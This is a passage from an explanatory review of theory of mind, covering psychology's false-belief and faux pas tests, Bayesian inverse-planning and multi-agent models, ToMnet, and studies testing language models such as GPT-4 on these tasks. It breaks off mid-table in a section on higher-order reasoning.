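# Theory of Mind in AI Agents and Language Models: How It Is Modelled, Tested and Trained

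## What theory of mind is and how psychologists test it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to oneself and others, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. For example, someone who sees a neighbour pat both pockets at the front door, sigh and walk back to the car easily infers that the neighbour wants to get in, expected the keys to be in a pocket and now thinks they are in the car. Psychologists have studied this ability since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then mostly in young children. Computer scientists have since tried to build it into artificial agents and to measure it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of their tests come from the research on children.

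The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes predictions possible. They showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee called Sarah short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas, which hung overhead in one tape and lay outside the bars in another. Sarah then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose, to avoid giving away the answer. She was right on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes were on the problem in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box before moving it.

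Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah had attributed to the actor a wish for the bananas and some knowledge of how to get them, but they conceded that this experiment could not rule out other explanations. Sarah might have picked the photograph that completed a familiar sequence of events, or the one that showed what she would have done in the cage herself. The second explanation requires her to have some idea of the actor's purpose but not of the actor's knowledge. Much of the later argument about children and machines is likewise about whether they could have reached the right answer in a simpler way.

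### Telling mental states apart

A woman gets up to fetch milk for her tea. She has a desire, which is how she wants things to be (milk in the tea), and a belief, which is how she thinks they are (there is a carton in the fridge). The belief can be wrong, since her son may have finished the carton at lunch. Knowledge, unlike belief, has to be true. She knows that the tea is ready because it is ready and she made it, but she cannot know that there is milk if there is none. Her intention is the plan she has settled on, to walk to the fridge, and she could have wanted milk all afternoon without planning to get it. When she opens the fridge and finds no carton, she is surprised because her belief was false and frustrated because her desire is unmet. Rakoczy (2022), who reviewed the research on early childhood, describes these emotions in this way and finds that children have a basic grasp of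 them at about four.

These states are linked, which makes them useful for prediction. People act to get what they want, given what they believe. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of how people come to see minds in moving figures, points out that an observer who knows two of a person's belief, desire and intention can therefore infer the third. If the woman wants milk and heads for the cellar, she presumably thinks there is milk in the cellar.

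Researchers have used the term "theory of mind" loosely, and some now want to change it. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, polled a panel of specialists and recommended "mentalizing" for the ability to attribute mental states, a definition that 90% of the panel accepted. They would keep "theory of mind" for the everyday knowledge about minds that people may draw on when they mentalize. In The Transmitter's *The case for redefining 'theory of mind'*, Quesque objects to the old usage because one either has a theory or does not, whereas test scores come in degrees. Work on AI has mostly kept the old usage, but the point about degrees still applies. It is often better to ask which tasks a system can do, and how reliably, than whether it has a theory of mind.

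### Why a false belief is the telling case

Several commentators on the chimpanzee paper, including the philosopher Dennett (1978) in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, saw that a better experiment would need to involve a false belief. Bloom and German (2000) explain why in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose that chocolate is in the basket, Ben is hungry, and Ann predicts that he will look in the basket. She may have reasoned about what Ben believes, or she may have reasoned only that people look for chocolate where it is. If Ben's belief is true, both kinds of reasoning lead to the same answer, so the test can't distinguish someone who understands his mind from someone who ignores it. If his belief is false, they lead to different answers.

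Wimmer and Perner turned this into a test for children in 1983, with a story about a boy whose mother moves his chocolate. Two years later Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, produced the simpler version that became standard, the Sally-Anne task. An experimenter acts it out with two dolls:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket.
2. Sally leaves the room.
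3. Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in her own box. The child sees this and Sally does not.
4. Sally comes back.
5. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket, but a child who answers from the facts says the box. The experimenter also asks control questions: which doll is which, where the marble really is, and where it was at the beginning. A child who gets these wrong has not followed the story, so that child's answer about Sally is not evidence either way. The result is informative when a child knows that the marble is in the box and still answers "the basket". In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing children passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children.

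Children usually start to pass the test at about the age of four. Rakoczy notes that younger children consistently name the place where the object really is, rather than guessing at random. The age is less firm than textbooks suggest. Some researchers had reported success in three-year-olds, and these conflicting findings led Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) to pool 178 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. According to Bloom and German, simpler questions or a memory aid can lower the age by six months to a year. Over the past two decades, other researchers have measured where infants look while they watch such scenes. They at first found signs of the ability far earlier, but larger studies have mostly failed to repeat the results on anticipatory looking.

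A child who fails the false-belief task may still understand that people can have false beliefs. The task also requires the child to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Bloom and German describe a similar task that doesn't involve beliefs. An experimenter hides a marble in a box behind a screen, then puts a second marble in another box in front of the screen and moves it to a basket. Three-year-olds also fail when asked where the marble behind the screen is. They may have trouble setting aside what they can see, whatever they understand about minds. Bloom and German conclude that success on a false-belief task is informative about a child or an animal, but failure need not be.

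### Other tests

In the unexpected-contents task, the experimenter shows the child a familiar container, such as an egg carton, and asks what is inside. After the child says eggs, the experimenter opens it to reveal a pen, closes it again, and asks what the child thought was inside before it was opened and what a friend who has not looked inside will think. Before about age four, children tend to answer "a pen" to both questions. The first question tests whether children can attribute mental states to themselves, which the Sally-Anne task does not cover. Rakoczy reports that children master both tasks, and several others that look quite different, at around the same age, and that scores on them correlate highly. This is a good reason to suspect that a single ability underlies them, at least in children.

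Researchers make the questions harder by nesting one mental state inside another. The number of nested states is the order of the question. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is first-order. For a second-order question, go back to the boy and his mother, and let the boy secretly watch her move the object. *Can theory of mind deficits be measured reliably*, a study of people with dementia, gives the question that follows: where does the mother think her son will look? The answer is the old place, although he will in fact go to the new one. Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four such steps are enough to make people uncomfortable. (Counts in the literature can differ by one, because some authors include the test-taker's own thought as a level.)

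The Strange Stories, which the psychologist Francesca Happé devised in the 1990s, deal with remarks that the speaker does not mean literally, such as white lies, double bluffs and sarcasm. In a story of this kind, a man tells his aunt that he loves the scarf she knitted, then puts it away in a drawer for good. The test-taker is asked whether what he said was true and why he said it. A good answer to the second question has to mention what he wanted his aunt to think or feel. According to *Theory of mind*, a review of methods, autistic people find it harder than others to explain the stories in terms of mental states.

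A faux pas test uses a story in which somebody says something hurtful or awkward without realising it. For example, a guest calls a vase hideous, not knowing that the host's daughter made it. The test-taker has to consider both what the guest doesn't know and how the host feels. *The influence of children’s theory of mind and sibling relationship quality* describes a children's version in which the experimenter asks whether anyone in the story made a blunder and, if the child says yes, who it was.

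### Two conditions for a valid test

Not everything that psychologists have used as a test of theory of mind tests it. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, went through the classic measures and found that most of them do not require the test-taker to represent another person's mental state. They proposed two conditions:

- **Non-merging.** The mental state in question must differ from the test-taker's own, so that answering for oneself gives the wrong result.
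- **Mentalizing.** No simpler process, such as a learned association, may be enough for success.

A false-belief question is meant to meet both conditions. A true-belief question meets neither, so the study *Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children with ASD* used true-belief items as fillers and did not count them as measures of theory of mind. A well-known test in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose a word for the expression also falls short. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports the objection that sorting expressions into categories is a matter of recognition and does not require people to represent a perspective that conflicts with their own. Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, checked 27 tasks for adults and judged that the Strange Stories and the faux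 pas test meet both conditions.

The non-merging condition requires a difference between two minds, but the difference need not be a false belief. Bloom and German cite an experiment in which two-year-olds saw someone put a toy on a high shelf while a parent was either in the room or out of it. When the children later asked for help, they named the toy and gestured towards the shelf more often if the parent had been away. A parent who had been away did not know where the toy was, but had no false belief about it. However, the children could have simply learned to explain more to people who have just come in, so the experiment may not meet the mentalizing condition.

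That condition is the hard one to check, because whether a simpler process would be enough depends on which simpler processes the test-taker has available. Even a test's internal consistency (how far its items agree with each other) varies with the population. On a task about hints in conversation, Tsui and colleagues found an internal consistency of 0.71 among people with schizophrenia and 0.55 among people without a diagnosis, where 0.70 is the usual minimum. A test that works for four-year-olds may not work for a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

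### Language models as test-takers

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on a very large collection of text by having it repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. To write an answer, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. None of these steps explicitly involves beliefs or desires, but people in stories and news reports often act on mistaken beliefs, so a model that could keep track of those beliefs would predict such text better. Studies in the past few years have tried to find out whether models learn to do this or learn something that only resembles it on the usual tests.

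A prompt is the text a user gives a model. Small changes in it can change the answer, so careful studies publish their prompts in full. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave models the Sally-Anne story, asked about the actual situation, then asked what the character believed, and in some cases asked for an explanation. The first question serves the same purpose as the control question in tests with children.

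Researchers noticed some years ago that models do better at mathematics and logic when the prompt tells them to work step by step. Developers then began to train models to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, a text for its own use, before it answers. De Haan and colleagues warn that traces do not always contain the reasoning that produced the answer, and that some companies show users only a summary.

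Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples or tasks. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on thousands of false-belief stories. After that, a high score on similar stories is hard to interpret.

Something similar can happen without anyone intending it. In 2000, Bloom and German already counted hundreds of articles and chapters on the false-belief task, and many such texts are now online with the story, the question and the correct answer. Developers collect training text from the web, so a model's training data very probably includes the Sally and Anne story. The model may then complete the story much as it would complete a nursery rhyme, in which case the test does not meet the mentalizing condition. De Haan and colleagues wrote new items for one of their tests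 because the originals were freely available and newer models might have trained on them.

New names and objects rule out recall of a particular text, but they are less effective at ruling out a learned pattern. After enough stories in which something moves behind somebody's back, a person or model can usually answer correctly with "she will look where she left it", without thinking about anyone's mind. One way to detect this is to let Sally watch through the keyhole as the marble goes from the basket to the box. She now knows the marble is in the box, so the pattern's answer, the basket, is wrong.

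## Cognitive models that infer beliefs and desires from behaviour

A rule about where people usually look fails on the keyhole story, but an understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions still works. Cognitive scientists have expressed this everyday understanding mathematically as a causal model of the mind, a single set of principles for how beliefs, desires and costs produce actions. They run the model backwards to infer from someone's actions what that person probably believed and wanted. Most of this research uses simple figures moving around small maps, which avoids the use of language and lets researchers calculate every probability.

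### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a belief and a desire and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what someone did and asks which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out the method for goals, and two years later the same researchers, in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), extended it to beliefs and desires together. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) still calls this the mainstream way of handling uncertainty in the field. It applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

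P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

P stands for probability and the upright bar for "given".

- **P(belief, desire | actions)** is what the observer wants to know: how probable a particular combination of belief and desire is, given what the person did.
- **P(actions | belief, desire)** is how probable those actions would be if the person did believe and want those things.
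- **P(belief, desire)** is the prior, which is how probable the combination was before the person did anything.
- **∝** means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms on the right for every combination on a list, then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to 100%.

The second of these terms needs an account of how people choose. The usual one is:

P(action | belief, desire) ∝ exp(β × utility)

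Utility is what the person expects to gain from an action minus what it costs her. Her expectation depends on her beliefs, so it can be wrong. The function exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. It turns any utility into a positive number, so even a bad option has some chance of being chosen. β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the best option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it rises she picks the best option more often.

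Suppose a woman wants an apple, which has a utility of 4 for her. Going to a nearby box reduces her utility by 1, and going to a basket at the far end of the garden reduces it by 4. β is 0.5. Before she moves, an observer thinks there is an 80% chance she believes the apple is in the box and a 20% chance she believes it is in the basket.

| Where she believes the apple is | Utility of going to the box | Utility of going to the basket | Probability that she goes to the basket |
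|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0.029 |
| Basket | 0 − 1 = −1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0.62 |

In the first row, exp(0.5 × 3) is 4.48 and exp(0.5 × −4) is 0.135. The probability of the basket is therefore 0.135 divided by the sum of the two, or 0.029.

She walks to the basket. The observer multiplies the prior probability of each belief by the probability that she would walk there if she held it. This gives 0.80 × 0.029 = 0.023 for the belief that the apple is in the box, and 0.20 × 0.62 = 0.124 for the belief that it is in the basket. After dividing by the total, the probability that she believes the apple is in the basket has risen from 20% to about 84%. If the observer knows that the apple is really in the box, they can infer that she probably has a false belief.

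Her effort is part of the evidence. If the basket had been as close as the box, the same choice would have raised the probability only to 65%, because a mistaken trip would have wasted less effort.

### The food-truck experiments

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's judgements follow this kind of calculation, using scenes like this one. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks, which sell Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. The campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes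 Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, although that truck never appears.

In the model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs accordingly, and plans an efficient way to get what he wants. An observer can therefore infer the student's beliefs either from what he could see or from what he did. The Sally-Anne task requires only the first kind of inference.

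In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of 73 scenes with different layouts, trucks and paths. After each one, they rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally believed about the far spot. In the second experiment, 176 people saw only his path. They knew which food carts he preferred and had to work out where the carts were.

Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. One assumes that the student knows where everything is, and another that walking takes him no effort. The third leaves out mental states and predicts people's ratings directly from his movement towards a spot. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

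| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Movement cues do about as well as the full model on beliefs, so the belief results alone would not show that people reason about minds. But the cues do worst on desires. They also needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, while the full model used the same principles in both.

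These figures measure agreement with people rather than accuracy, because a triangle on a screen has no real beliefs to check the answers against. The researchers also left out five scenes in which the student's path made no sense for a rational agent, so the figures don't cover how people judge such behaviour.

*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players look for treasure and need an amulet to get past a barrier. There are several wizards on the map, and only one of each colour has the amulet. On each turn, a player either takes a step or watches another character take one. That character usually knows which wizard has the amulet but may be after a different treasure, so watching could waste time. The paper's model uses inverse planning to estimate how much the character's next few steps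 would reveal, and weighs this against the time lost by waiting. Across four experiments, its predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their behaviour at 0.90 to 0.95. A version that inferred goals and beliefs but ignored the lost time watched for too long.

### Agents that model each other

The student in the food-truck scenes doesn't have to reason about anyone else's thoughts. Most social situations are harder because the person whose thoughts we are trying to infer may also be trying to infer ours. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) gives the standard mathematical treatment of this problem.

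These models start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes one agent acting on incomplete information. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions and their effects, the observations each state tends to produce, and the rewards. The agent assigns probabilities to the states and updates them after each observation. For example, a contestant faces two doors, one hiding a prize with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. One growl from the left raises the contestant's confidence that the tiger is there from 50% to 85%, and a second raises it to 97%. With one move left, opening the other door is better than listening only if that confidence is above 90%.

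Now add a second contestant, who can also listen and open doors. Whenever anyone opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, and everything heard before becomes worthless. The first contestant therefore has to predict when the second will open a door, which depends on what the second has heard. An interactive POMDP handles this by putting models of the other agent, including its beliefs, into the list of possible states. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build these up in levels:

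- **Level 0.** The agent has beliefs about the tiger only, and treats the other's actions as random disturbances.
- **Level 1.** It also has beliefs about what a level-0 opponent believes. It can work out that the opponent has probably heard two growls from the left and is about to open the right-hand door.
- **Level 2.** It has beliefs about a level-1 opponent, who is in turn working out what the first agent believes about the tiger.

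The levels correspond to the orders of false-belief questions, so a second-order question requires level 2. The observer in the food-truck experiments is at level 1.

The computation required grows exponentially with the level of nesting. If an agent considers M possible models at each level, solving the problem at level l means solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs, each of which can be very hard to solve. If nesting is unlimited, no program can compute the exact answer. Stopping at a fixed level makes the problem more manageable, but the agent may then mispredict an opponent who reasons more deeply.

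*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) presents a version that needs less computation, with the amount growing only in proportion to the number of levels. It achieves this by assuming that every agent can see the complete state of the world. Agents can therefore still be wrong about what another agent will do, but not about the state itself, such as where the tiger is.

### A model that learns by watching

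All of these models need a researcher to write down how agents see, reason and choose. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, wanted a computer to learn this from examples. Their system, ToMnet, has three neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers:

- The **character net** takes recordings of an agent's past behaviour and reduces them to a short list of numbers describing that agent.
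- The **mental state net** takes those numbers and what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and produces a second list for its present state of mind.
- The **prediction net** takes both lists and the current scene, and predicts the agent's next move, which object it will collect and where it will go.

Training adjusts all three networks together to bring the predictions closer to what the agents do, and nobody specifies what the numbers should mean. Because the examples come from many agents, ToMnet also learns what agents are generally like and can make reasonable predictions about a new one from very little evidence. For instance, after a single episode in which an agent went out of its way to reach a distant object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for the same object again from any starting point. The prediction was less certain when an agent had taken the nearest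 object.

A version of the Sally-Anne task tested ToMnet on agents that had learned to collect objects in small grid mazes. Each agent could see only the 5-by-5 block of squares around it. It preferred one of four objects but first had to step on a particular square, which had a one-in-ten chance of making the objects swap places. If the swap happened within view, the agent usually changed course. If it happened out of view, the agent headed back to where its object had been. ToMnet received information about the whole grid, including every swap. After training on 40 agents, it correctly predicted that 40 new ones would go back to the old place when they had missed the swap.

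It did not learn exactly how far the agents could see, and overestimated the effect of distant swaps. Its predictions followed the same pattern even when its training had included no swaps.

This test meets the non-merging condition, since an answer based on the true position would be wrong. It is less clear whether it meets the mentalizing condition, because the rule "agents return to where they last saw the object" would produce much the same predictions without any notion of belief. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that watching competent agents with limited sight is enough to produce this result, and they do not attribute it to anything special in ToMnet's design.

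The researchers also trained a version of ToMnet to state where an agent believed each object was. It did this well, but its training examples had to include the agents' own reports of their beliefs, and they point out that people's beliefs are rarely so accessible. The experiments were also limited because ToMnet always saw the whole scene and only watched, so it never had to use a prediction to decide what to do.

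ToMnet's lists of numbers do not separate beliefs from desires, so it is hard to use them to predict what an agent would do if it believed something else. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network that does separate them, using simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations, some of which they wrongly think are closed. The network estimates each pedestrian's beliefs and preferences, then predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path. Researchers can therefore edit a belief and see how the prediction changes. Marking a place as closed made the network less likely to predict it, though the researchers call the effect complex. Editing the preferences moved the predictions towards places that suited the new preferences. As with ToMnet's statements about beliefs, training required the correct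 mental states, which here came from the simulator.

### Objections and replies

The woman might also have walked to the basket because she knows the apple is in the box but wants a pear, and rightly thinks there is one in the basket. If the pear is worth 4 to her and the apple nothing, the formula gives the walk a probability of 0.62, as before. Since the walk is equally probable under both explanations, only their prior probabilities can make one more likely than the other. Further observations often help. If she passes a bowl of pears the next day without stopping, the pear explanation becomes less likely.

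Some ambiguities remain no matter how much behaviour we observe. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) distinguish what an agent wants from its planner, the procedure that turns wants into actions. They prove that any set of wants fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, we could reverse the sign of every utility and of β. The woman would then dislike apples and enjoy long walks, but tend to choose what is worst for her. The product β × utility would stay the same, and so would the model's predictions in every situation.

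Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this second explanation, though it seems far more complicated, is about as simple as the first by the usual mathematical measure, the length of the shortest program that describes it. An observer therefore has to assume something that behaviour alone cannot establish, such as that people generally try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann think people share such assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational. Inverse planning at least makes its assumption explicit by requiring β to be positive.

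β allows for random slips, but many real mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed 18 people a figure in a maze that was trying to reach a red gem behind two locked doors. It used a key on the first door without collecting the others it needed, and got stuck at the second. As soon as it opened the first door, people saw that it wanted the red gem, but the standard model raised the probability that it wanted a yellow gem, which it could still reach without a key. A good planner who wanted the red gem would not have wasted the key, so the model treated the mistake as evidence of a different goal.

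Alanqary and colleagues replaced the ideal planner with one that looks a few steps ahead, acts, then plans again, and occasionally slips. Across all scenes in that experiment, the model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's, higher than the standard model's. It did slightly worse than simpler models on scenes where the only mistakes were random slips.

Baker and colleagues give a different answer to the objection that people are not rational. Their model describes how people judge others, and people may expect others to be more rational than they are. The assumption of rationality could then be false of human behaviour and still belong in a model of human judgement. This is a good defence of the food-truck results, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants a robot to find out what somebody really wants.

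Another difficulty is that these models can require a lot of computation. The apple example has only two beliefs and two actions, but ten objects that could each be in any of ten places make ten billion possible worlds. A belief gives each world a probability, and the observer needs a plan for every combination of belief and desire being considered. Baker and colleagues accept that exact planning of this kind is intractable in general, though approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states.

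The method in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tracks a limited sample of possible plans and extends them only as new actions come in. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) applies sampling to agents that model each other, and *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) uses trained neural networks to speed up inference in the same kind of problem. Any sample may leave out the right explanation because that explanation looked unlikely at the start.

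A model may also lack the right explanation because nobody thought of it. Alanqary and colleagues gave their model a fixed set of goals, and say they do not address how people come up with the possibilities. If the woman went to the basket because she heard a kitten in it, the apple model would still give an 84% chance that she thought the apple was there. Systems such as *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) now use a language model to propose the possibilities.

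It is harder to see how anyone could list the thoughts that people express in language. Baker and colleagues give the example of Harold, who believes that the morning star is not nearly as beautiful as Julie wants him to think she is, and leave open whether their approach can be extended to such beliefs.

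## Language models on tests made for people

Unlike inverse planning, a language model does not need a list of the beliefs someone might hold. It accepts ordinary prose, so researchers can give it the same stories they give to children and adults and compare the answers. These comparisons became common in 2023.

### Kosinski's false-belief tasks

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did about as well on false-belief tests as nine-year-old children. In one item, a written form of the unexpected-contents task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, so she reads the label. Kosinski gave the model unfinished sentences and recorded how probable it made each ending. The model's answers distinguished what was in the bag from what Sam thought was in it. After "She believes that the bag is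 full of", the probability of "chocolate" was 99%. After a sentence in which Sam opens the bag and looks inside, the probability of "popcorn" was 100%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, the version Kosinski published in 2024, tested 11 models on 40 new tasks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks by hand to prevent models from recalling them from training. Each task combined a false-belief story with controls in which the character's belief was true, and repeated these stories with the objects swapped. A model had to get all eight stories right to solve a task, so one that always answered with a false belief would have scored zero. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds did in earlier studies.

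Psychologists accept these tests as measures of theory of mind in children. Kosinski argued from such results that either a model that passes the tests has theory of mind too, or the tests do not measure it and psychologists need to re-examine them. He preferred the first option.

### Small changes, wrong answers

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) appeared within weeks of the 2023 paper and changed one or two details at a time in two of that paper's stories. In one version, the bag is transparent plastic, and the text adds that you can see what is inside. Sam still reads the "chocolate" label, but she can now see the popcorn, so she should believe that the bag contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

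In the other story, a Sally-Anne task, Mark moves a cat from John's basket to a box while John is away. Ullman made four changes to each story, each of which makes the original answer ("chocolate" or the basket) wrong or unsupported.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
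| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits *on* the basket and then *on* the box, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The answers were also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When the transparent-bag prompt ended with "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a 58% probability and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure here too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which made "chocolate" the likelier ending.

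Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 3 × 7 correctly but fails on 213 × 261. It has probably memorised a table and is not 99% of the way to multiplication, because a machine that had learned the method could also multiply larger numbers. The argument is good as long as the harder item tests the same ability as the easy ones, and much of the later debate has been about whether Ullman's items do.

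Ullman tried only a handful of stories. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira and colleagues applied the same kinds of change systematically to Kosinski's material. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's posture. On the transparent-container stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the models were consistently following the label.

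### What the altered stories measure

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks. This objection is weak against Shapira and colleagues, who used many more tasks.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gave a better reply by testing 757 adults as well as models on altered stories of this kind. The GPT models did poorly, as before, but the adults also failed on half of the alterations. The researchers add that many of the changes affect the physical scene. A wrong answer about a transparent box might mean that the reader stuck to the familiar script, or only that they did not think about what transparency implies.

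Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which reasoning step language models get wrong. They used 14 stories about transparent containers. In one, Anna reads the label "jam" on a transparent container of ice cream and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. They added a few words at a time to spell out a step that a human reader would take without thinking, and asked about each story 20 times.

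GPT-4 was right 20% of the time on the unmodified stories, and replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference. Adding that Anna looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. The last addition also makes the story longer and mentions Anna's mind, either of which might have helped by itself. But the score was only 27% when she instead recognised what was written on the label, and 56% when she "visualizes" the contents. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the most helpful wording.

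Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the story to familiar ones, since their additions made the stories no more like the standard task. That seems right, but the most helpful wording stated what Anna knew, and working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind. Pi and colleagues accept this, and describe the models' ability as less robust than people's. On these stories, GPT-4 could infer what Anna wanted when given what she knew, but it usually failed to infer her knowledge from what was in front of her.

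### A wider set of tests

The main study by Strachan and colleagues used five tests: false belief, irony, hints (working out what somebody wants from an indirect remark), the Strange Stories and faux pas. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test for comparison.

Models and people both scored close to perfect on false-belief tests. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories, but much lower on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model overall, scored lower than people on those three tests but higher on faux pas, where it was almost always right.

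In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and only "no" counts as correct. GPT-4 correctly said that Jill would be hurt, but typically answered that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew, which is strictly true. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every item right. They conclude that it could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it not to state things without evidence.

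On the original faux pas test, the correct answer was always that the speaker did not know, so a model that assumed ignorance every time would get full marks. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker knew, in another that the speaker did not know, and in the third it suggested neither. A new sample of 900 people distinguished the three versions, and so did GPT-4. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the version that implied knowledge from the neutral one, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, including those where most people saw none. Its higher score than people on the original test therefore probably did not reflect better understanding, and the original scores ranked the two models in the wrong order.

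Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that GPT-4 had probably seen these tests in training. Strachan and colleagues had anticipated this criticism and written new items for every publicly available test. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the originals, so it is unlikely that the model was repeating memorized answers. It could still have been using a learned pattern, because the new items kept the logic of the old ones.

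### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Most of these tests involve one or two mental states at a time. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested up to sixth order in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They count the reader's own thought as one order, so their sixth-order statements have five nested mental states in the story. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters thought or felt and ten about facts, to check that the reader had followed the story.

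The researchers counted a model's answer as "true" or "false" according to which word it assigned the higher probability. They also collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged one statement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the statements about mental states. The researchers tested Flan-PaLM, a Google model, in early 2023 and GPT-4 in January 2024.

| Order, counting the reader | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
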